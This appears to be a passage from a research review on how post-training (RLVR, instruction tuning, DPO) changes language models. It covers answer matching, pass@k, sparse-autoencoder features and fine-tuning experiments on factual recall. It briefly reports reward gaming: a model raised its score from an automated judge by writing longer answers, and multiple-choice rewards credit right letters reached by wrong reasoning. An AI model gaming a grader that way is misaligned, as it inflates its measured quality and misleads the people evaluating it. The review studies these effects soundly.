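| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
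| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result differed from the program's, the model picked the right option but could not solve the problem unaided. The result for cloze scoring is a reason for caution about earlier evidence that used this method, including the comparison of newer and older base models on MMLU. But cloze scoring does not let a model write out its working, which matters much more for competition mathematics than for recalling a fact.

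On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the researchers compared the methods with human graders. Several matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without options. Rankings also changed, and several commercial models built for chat moved up. Multiple-choice rankings may therefore undervalue models trained mainly for conversation, although these models differ from their rivals in many other ways.

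Answer matching works only when a question has one correct answer and is clear without its options. More than half of the questions didn't meet these requirements, and the remaining set was skewed towards science and mathematics. The fall on GPQA-Diamond applies to this selected set. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

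### What is known about training

Most of these experiments compare finished models. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models make more use of the answer options than other models. Reasoning training may well be the cause, but their comparison can't establish that because the two groups also differ in their developers, pretraining data and size.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied training directly. RLVR on multiple-choice questions rewards the right letter even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. They model the chance of this happening as

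P(right option | wrong reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is how strongly the model favours the right option for other reasons, such as obviously wrong alternatives. With four options, λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, unsound reasoning earns a reward 42.5% of the time. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoided this problem by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them without options.

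Guo and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options. Models did best when the test had as many options as the training questions. On a ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two. The researchers then had the model write eight more wrong answers for each two-option question. Training on the expanded questions raised its score to 56.1%, and using wrong answers from a much stronger model instead worked no better.

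The questions and right answers were the same throughout, so most of the six-point difference came from the number of options. More options also make lucky guesses rarer during training, but this does not fully explain the results, because ten-option training was not best for every test. Part of what the models learned was therefore how to handle a list of a particular length.

The difficulty of the wrong answers also mattered. After training on two-option questions, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on the ten-option test when the training questions used the easiest wrong answers and 47.0% when they used the hardest. Easy wrong answers presumably let the model earn rewards by elimination. These results come from RLVR and may not apply to training on human preferences, which doesn't include answer options unless developers add them.

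*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a technical report on a small language model, gives MMLU scores for several base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions, all tested with lettered answer options shown. Post-training added 14 to 17 points to the scores of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, whose base versions scored 31.2% and 23.0%. It slightly lowered the scores of Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, whose base versions had already scored between 42.6% and 60.0%.

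The Gamayun team attributes the difference to the amount of pretraining, but OLMo 2 had less than half as much pretraining text as Llama 3.2. Instruction data in pretraining may explain it better. Gamayun's base model scored 29.0% before the team added such data and 43.9% afterwards, and post-training raised the score only to 46.4%.

Lim and Lim show that the measured effect of instruction tuning can depend on the option labels. The table gives the percentage-point change in MMLU-Pro accuracy from a base model to its instruction-tuned version.

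| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0 | +13.9 | +1.0 | +30.3 |
| | 3 | +27.0 | +0.7 | +16.6 |
| Llama 8B | 0 | +4.6 | +8.1 | +2.0 |
| | 3 | +13.6 | −9.2 | +10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | +8.0 | −0.1 | +6.8 |
| | 3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

With three solved examples, the Llama model shows an alignment bonus of nearly 14 points if the options have letters and an alignment tax of 9 points if they have numbers. For Qwen 14B, numbering the options reduces the apparent gain to a point or less. Most of the gain with letters therefore probably came from replying with the label the prompt asked for.

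Studies that test a base model and its post-trained version both with options and with free answers are scarce. The comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT under letter and cloze scoring comes close, but cloze scoring doesn't ask a model to produce an answer. A full set of four scores would allow a useful calculation. Rearranging the formula for E gives

rise in A_MC = (k − 1)/k × rise in A_FT + rise in E.

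Suppose a base model scores 62.5% with four options and 50% without them, so that E is zero, and its post-trained version scores 80% and 60%. Of the 17.5-point rise with options, 7.5 points come from answering more questions unaided and 10 from making more use of the options. Both models would need to give answers that the graders can read. If the base model gave long, unclear answers when it had no options, A_FT would be too low and E too high. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, uses a procedure that could help. The model answers without seeing the options, and a separate matcher then assigns its answer to one of them or to none.

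## Repeated sampling and internal analysis of models before and after training

A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on another attempt, because software usually picks each token partly at random. If a base model already gives the right answer sometimes, later training may have made that answer more likely without creating the ability to find it. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question many times before and after training. Others examine how training changed the model's internal activity or its choice of individual words. Most of this work concerns RLVR, not training on human preferences.

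### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled replies is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw a larger number n of replies, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct reply. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten replies, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is just the ordinary accuracy, 20%.

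One model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k when k is large. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, while a trained version solves 60 of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40. The trained model's pass@1 would be 54%, and the base model's 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve practically all 100, while the trained model would still solve only 60.

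Pass@k is not very informative on multiple-choice tests. Someone guessing at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. In 64 tries, the chance of missing it every time is about one in a hundred million. Models don't guess uniformly at random, but a high pass@k on such a test needn't reflect any knowledge.

Researchers therefore mostly use programming and open-ended mathematics problems, but guessing can affect results even there. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer within 256 tries 23% of the time and within 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

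### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. The paper found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, after multiple-choice questions were removed from the latter.

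They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a long training run on competition problems. The table gives percentages.

| RLVR steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

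On new problems, accuracy nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by five points. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already find, but worse at reaching some others.

The evidence that RLVR added few newly solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it always removes some. When the researchers compared six RLVR algorithms on MATH500, all six trained models had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The base model was already at 96.2%, so there was little room to improve.

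Some of the rise in pass@1 may have come from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, and without them the models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical replies. Repeated sampling largely makes up for this, because a model that gives a legible answer only a third of the time still gets many chances in 256 attempts. But repeated sampling can't separate better formatting from better reasoning, since both would raise pass@1 more than pass@256.

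To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the replies to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could sometimes answer without working them out. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain how the base model caught up, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

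The problems solved before and after training also overlapped heavily. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, and it scored well above its base model at every k. So a large number of attempts isn't enough by itself for a base model to catch up.

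### Replies to Yue and colleagues

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a reply only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They had a language model judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

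This is the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues, but the result depends on how the judge grades reasoning. Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as both accurate and complete, so a base model that skips steps might fail even when its method is right. When Yue and colleagues manually read the reasoning of other models, they found no such advantage for the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO, which reinforces the replies with above-average rewards in each group. Let p be the share of replies with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the spread of rewards within the group. On average, GRPO reinforces a sound reply with strength

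(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

which is positive as long as sound reasoning is more likely to succeed. Training that rewards only answers can therefore improve reasoning too. But if p is zero, there are no sound replies to reinforce, so the theorem explains how sound reasoning could become more common, not how it could first appear.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap. GRPO scores each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one reply in eight is right, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

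Their remedy is to sample each training problem 256 times, find problems at the edge of what the model can do, and train it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before further RLVR. They repeated this three times with each of five models. Across three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models never solved, the new models solved 226. The published totals imply that the new models also failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

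These gains are hard to interpret. The stronger model's solutions brought in outside information, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone creates abilities. Some of the starting scores also seem too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 15.2% on MATH500 and solved only 78.2% of the problems in 256 attempts, although it was built for reasoning and Wen and colleagues relied on it to judge other models' mathematics. Cut-off or unreadable replies may account for some of the "unsolved" problems. For three of the five models, the problem counts also don't match the reported percentages.

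Ordinary RLVR gave mixed results in the same experiments. It raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 73.6% to 55.4% for a Llama model on MATH500. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found changes in both directions, but more questions lost all their correct replies after RLVR than gained their first.

Another possibility is that most training runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles from prolonged training of a small reasoning model. But gains in average accuracy don't establish that this range has expanded, because a model can also make them by solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably.

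*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers first fine-tuned models to reason forwards, backwards or in either direction on problems with two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning. The models trained on one strategy could extend it to problems with six to nine steps, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. The model trained on both did better because it learned which to use. None of the models developed a strategy that was missing from its fine-tuning, although handling longer problems is arguably itself an improvement.

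### Features inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside the model for the effect of training. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few patterns, called *features*, from a large dictionary. In the main experiment, each list had 1,536 numbers and the dictionary had 12,288 features, of which only 32 could be active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens that activate it most.

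Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues solved this by training a single autoencoder on data from 13 stages of a training run, which let them measure how much each feature's average activity changed between the first stage and the last.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned. After 600 steps of RLVR on mathematics, most of the change was in about ten features near the output. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, LaTeX markers and the start of new steps. Those that became less active responded to details such as the people, objects and units in a problem.

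The reward required the right number inside an answer tag or box, so formatting changes were to be expected. To test whether these features affected the score, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the starting model's internal activity without changing its weights. In the table, strict accuracy requires the tag or box, and lenient accuracy does not.

| Model | Strict accuracy (%) | Lenient accuracy (%) | Replies with a tag or box (%) |
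|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RLVR | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, so they were enough to make the model present its answers as the trained model did. Lenient accuracy rose by three points after RLVR, well within the margin of error.

Longer training had a larger effect on reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. The format changes came much earlier, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features was complete within 50 steps. A short training run could therefore make RLVR appear to teach only format, because the run would end before the slower improvement in reasoning.

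The researchers also identified features the model needs for arithmetic. Blocking them in a trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K under lenient scoring from 35.8% to 24.2%, while blocking a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model produced only about 6 of the 34 points that RLVR added in that comparison. So the finding that adding a few features can reproduce the effect of training applies to presentation, not calculation.

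Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token but got right after RLVR. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once, although they had looked unsolvable from a single reply. Its average accuracy on them was already 23.5%, so these solutions were not flukes. However, GSM8K is an easy test by current standards, and the result may not apply to problems that a base model hardly ever solves.

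Prompting produced a similar result on GSM8K. Solved examples in the prompt raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RLVR without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%, so RLVR added something there that those examples could not.

### The few tokens that RLVR changes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a model's token choices have to change to produce the gain. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0%, and a version trained from it by RLVR scored 19.3%. At each token, a program compared the two models' most probable choices. If they differed, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled a token from the base model.

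The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain. Legibility can't explain much of this. In a related run, about 12% of the base model's replies had no final answer. If those replies had included answers that were right as often as the rest, the base model's score would have risen only from 10.0% to about 11.4%.

Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, raised its score to 13.2%, a surprisingly large 35% of the gain from training. Other habits did not help when copied mechanically. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points cut its score to 4.5%. It seems to matter that the model writes "Wait" when something needs checking.

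The mixed replies averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent meant that the trained model made about 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. The base model's own replies averaged only 3,248 tokens. Among successful replies to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. RLVR had left most of the model's choices unchanged, but nobody could have written the useful changes down as a short list of rules.

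With 256 attempts, the mixture also solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5% against 61.4%. The base model solved 61.6%, and the difference between it and the mixture could be due to chance. RLVR may therefore teach choices that help on problems the trained model itself no longer solves, perhaps because its replies have become too similar. Zhang and colleagues caution that a limited number of attempts can't reveal every solution a model could produce, so their results don't show that RLVR created new solutions.

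### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues had made a broader version of this argument about alignment training in *LIMA* (2023). Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which of the formats it already knows to use with people. As evidence, they showed that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into one that follows instructions well. If the hypothesis is right, most of an alignment bonus should come from format and elicitation.

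Critics interpreted the statement differently because it doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) understood it to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and found that many tasks need much more training. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted only gains from changes to a model's output layer as superficial, and found that these changes were not enough for GSM8K.

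The 2026 paper replaces the vague terms with a length. Let θ be a model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. Then

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, but not standard software libraries. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model needs only a short program for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one. This definition also resolves the objection about further training, because a short program may be enough for a good score even if the model's best score requires a far longer one.

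Such differences occur. The base model OLMo3-32B scored below 30% on GSM8K without adaptation, but a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised this to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and longer ones added little. The smaller SmolLM3 needed gigabytes to reach its best score. The same method was also applied to a task closer to alignment training, IFEval, which tests whether models follow automatically checkable instructions. Programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes were enough for all three base models to reach the best scores found on IFEval.

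A program of so few bytes can't hold much mathematics, so most of OLMo3-32B's gain must have used abilities already in the weights. But the program's length doesn't show which abilities it activated. It could have led the model to put its answer in the right place or to work step by step, and only the first is purely a matter of format.

The reformulation also sets no limit on how long a program can be before adaptation stops being superficial. Nor does it explain why a very short program is enough for a high score after post-training. Training may have made old abilities easier to reach, or it may have stored new ones in the weights. The developers of SmolLM3 and OLMo3 had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which makes the second explanation more plausible for that test.

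### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of a training method doesn't show whether it creates abilities. Imitation can teach a model new abilities if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already has in some cases. Li and Liu call a change *elicitation* if it makes behaviour the model can already produce in practice more likely, and *creation* if it expands the range of behaviour the model can produce in practice.

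Li and Liu define "practical" reach as what a model can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. They include the limit because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so a base model can in principle produce almost any proof or essay, regardless of its abilities. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

Part of the argument concerns how much elicitation alone can achieve. RLHF usually rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply y is proportional to

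p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its old probability, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 replies, right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A dramatic improvement is therefore compatible with elicitation, provided that the training process finds the rare successes.

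Li and Liu treat such rare but reachable behaviour as elicitation. They reserve "creation" for cases where ordinary sampling can't reliably get through the intermediate steps, so training needs search, tools, feedback on each step or new information. The boundary depends on how many replies a study samples. An answer that appears once in 1,000 replies has a 23% chance of turning up in 256 attempts and is almost certain to turn up in 10,000, so two studies could classify the same training differently.

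It matters more why the base model produced the right answer. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved the 29 problems in almost a quarter of its attempts, far more often than guessing could explain, so it is fair to say it already had the ability. But one right answer in 1,000 attempts at an AIME problem is what random guessing would produce, so it is not evidence of ability unless sound working supports it.

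Even if a base model occasionally solves a problem with sound working, training may still have added something important. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve the problem in about 1.5% of attempts, so its pass@256 is 98%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will solve the problem in 67% of attempts. The model now makes a tenth as many mistakes, which we would call better mathematics in a student, rather than better test-taking. But pass@256 can rise by only two percentage points, so a researcher might conclude from it that the solution was already present.

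Repeated sampling can be just as misleading about facts. A model that can place a composer's birth only within a 50-year range might spread its guesses evenly over those years. Each guess would have a 2% chance of being right, and 256 attempts would include the right year more than 99% of the time. If training then led the model to give the right year every time, it would have learned the date, even though repeated sampling would almost certainly have produced the correct answer before training.

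## Experiments on whether fine-tuning adds knowledge

Another way to find out what training adds is to control what the training examples contain. If no example mentions a composer, training can't have taught the model the composer's birth date, so a reliable improvement on questions like this must have another cause. Researchers have also removed the meaning from training instructions, applied the same training to weak and strong base models, and trained on one topic before testing on others. These experiments help because the possible explanations of a gain also predict improvement on different subjects and facts.

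| What the model learned | Where its scores should rise |
|---|---|
| An answer format | On every subject tested in that format, but not in other formats |
| A skill in one subject | On new problems in that subject, in any format |
| Particular facts | Only on questions that depend on those facts, in any format |
| Better recall of stored facts | On questions about facts that the training examples left out |

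Researchers who use audit tests in schools reason similarly, but they can seldom choose exactly what a teacher covers. The table shows cases in which training teaches a model only one of these things, though real training may teach several at once.

### Instructions stripped of their meaning

An early experiment suggested that instruction tuning mainly taught models which answers were allowed. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on hundreds of language tasks and tested it on new ones. Each task came with a definition explaining what to do. In one version, they cut each definition to a list of the permitted labels, or deleted it if the task had no such list, and the model did almost as well as with full definitions.

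In another version, the solved example in each training prompt had a wrong answer of the right type, but the answer the model was trained to give was still correct. This also made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task.

Kung and Peng then compared the model with a program that picked a permitted label at random. Before training, T5 gave a permitted label 27% of the time and the right one 13%. After training on a single item per task, these figures rose to 97% and 43%. The random program scored 42.6%, so a gain of 30 points had left the model no better than random guessing. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, nine points more than guessing can explain.

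Invalid labels also distorted comparisons between models. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0%, below random guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When the researchers restricted both models to permitted labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and overtook their own model, which rose from 44.3% to 47.1%.

The experiment shows that the models hardly needed the definitions, but it doesn't show that they learned only the format. Even with stripped definitions, the training data still paired each input with its correct answer, so a model could learn more than the format from those pairs. LLaMA-7B, a larger model, scored 4.4% before training, 59.2% after training with full definitions, and 56.6% after training with stripped ones. Both scores after training are well above random guessing. Kung and Peng did not test RLHF or any model with more than 7 billion parameters.

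### Facts that are new to the model

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can add facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked a model factual questions without answer options to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

Fine-tuning can add facts, but in this experiment the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about other facts it had known before, and this effect grew with the share of unknown facts in the training set. The effect also spread to kinds of question that the training set didn't include.

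A benchmark's total score can hide both gains and losses. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model the answers to 40 questions on a 1,000-question test but makes it miss 50 others it used to get right. Its score falls by one percentage point, which looks like a small alignment tax, although the model has learned 40 new facts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues) describes two possible reasons for the damage. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts may therefore teach it to make up answers. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Dang and colleagues point out that earlier studies mixed types of knowledge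 in training, so they built an artificial dataset to separate them.

Gekhman and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format. All their training sets used the same question format, yet the choice of facts affected how well the model later used its existing knowledge. Training only on the facts the model already recalled most reliably did not give the best results. This is evidence against a strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it comes from one model and one kind of question. Some of the "unknown" facts may also have already been in the model's weights.

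### Recalling facts that training never mentioned

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall of stored facts. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, and removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which can itself help a model recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) made four reasoning models answer factual questions without thinking first, and the models did 6.9% worse on average.

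The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so this was closer to RLVR than to RLHF. A larger language model compared each reply with a reference answer and accepted different wordings, so any format gain could only have been small. Human graders agreed with it on 92% of 200 sampled replies. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in percent. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and is a common alternative to reinforcement learning in alignment training.

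| Test | Before | Imitating correct answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| PopQA (less famous subjects) | 20.5 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA (very hard questions) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The 14-point gain on Natural Questions can't come from new facts, since the training set left out the facts in the test. Greater consistency doesn't fully explain the gain either. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models raised accuracy only slightly, though a similar method can help a great deal in mathematics. The original models' most common answer was often wrong, and training changed which answer was most common.

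Repeated sampling suggests that the original models could already produce most of the newly correct answers. With 256 attempts per question, they did nearly as well as the trained models. Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that the original models got wrong when they always chose the most probable next token. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 random samples, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time. If it had never appeared, the figure was 6% to 13%. The researchers interpret even these last correct answers as stored facts that the original model had been very unlikely to express, but some could be lucky guesses by a model that had become better at guessing.

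The choice of training questions made a large difference. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up only 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equal number of easy questions produced 31%. Both sets teach the same answer format, so format alone can't easily explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nearly every reply to an easy question earns the same reward, which gives reinforcement learning little signal to learn from.

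The gains also carried over from one set of questions to another, except when SimpleQA was involved, so training had not just taught the models the conventions of one test. PopQA may be a partial exception, since simple imitation produced four fifths of the gain there. Its questions follow a few templates, and a model may benefit from learning what kind of answer each requires. The lack of any gain on SimpleQA fits the view that this training improves a model's access to facts it already has but can't supply missing ones.

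Better prompting can have a similar effect on recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, on a test of medical concepts. R1 led by 24 points. A prompt that guided V3 step by step through the hierarchy of concepts cut the lead to 7 points, so most of the lead can't have come from facts that only R1 had. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning on one set of facts improved recall of other facts that are common in text but that the model had previously failed to produce.

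For multiple-choice benchmarks, these results mean that a model can make a real improvement in answering factual questions without learning new facts. Better recall isn't test-taking skill in the sense used here, because it also helps a user who asks a question without listing any options. Preference training may not have the same effect. The DPO column shows average gains of at most 1.6 points, even though this experiment used DPO specifically to improve factual answers.

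### The same training on weaker and stronger base models

A format should be about as easy to teach to a weak model as to a strong one. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *How2Everything* to check a gain in writing step-by-step instructions. The tested model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps required. A judge model then checks its instructions against a reference for any error that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a task about selling a share of a jointly owned apartment because it left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond.

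Chang, Lo and colleagues took copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different times during pretraining and gave each the same post-training, imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Imitation added 3 to 5 points to every copy. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the copy that had completed a tenth of its pretraining and 20.3 points to the one that had completed all of it. They conclude that the gains depend on abilities acquired in pretraining and do not come mainly from format.

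The growing gain alone doesn't establish this. Suppose one model can work out 10% of the procedures and another 40%, and each loses half of its correct answers to bad formatting. Fixing the format would add 5 points to the first score and 20 to the second, although both models had learned only how to format their answers.

Better formatting is unlikely to explain the 20-point gain. In a separate measurement at the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B wrote the wrong number of steps in only 3.4% of its answers and repeated a step in 1.5%. Fixing these errors could not have added 20 points, and the imitation stage had probably fixed many of them already.

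Reinforcement learning could still have taught the model to raise its scores from the judge without writing better instructions. Longer instructions tend to score higher, so the researchers rewarded models for staying close to the length of the reference. With this control, Qwen3-8B improved from 38.5% to 48.6%. In a preliminary run without it, the model reached 67.0% by writing answers about 50% longer than the reference. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but a gain of that size shows that test-taking skill can raise scores substantially even without answer options. The gain with the length control is more convincing because most of it remained when other models judged the answers. It was 10.1 points with the judge used in training, 8.8 with GPT-5 and 8.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

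Familiarity with the source text also made little difference to scores. The researchers included some of the web pages behind the test questions in a late stage of pretraining, up to ten times each. A 7B model became very good at predicting the text of these pages, but its score on procedures taken from them rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%. A model can therefore nearly memorise a text without getting much better at the task the text describes.

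### Training on one topic and testing on others

Chang, Lo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on instructions from a single topic and tested it on all 14 topics. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Training topics | Average gain | Gain on science and technology | Gain on food and dining | Gain on crime and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| Science and technology only | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
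| Food and dining only | 5.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

Training only on science improved the model's legal instructions almost as much as training on every topic did, so knowledge of each topic can't explain much of the gain. It seems more likely that the model learned a broad skill, such as including every necessary step and quantity, than that it learned only the format. Learning the format would explain the gains from science, but recipes use the same numbered steps and training on them helped less. Scientific procedures may give a model more practice at the broader skill than recipes do. But the experiment used one model and only 500 test questions per topic, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

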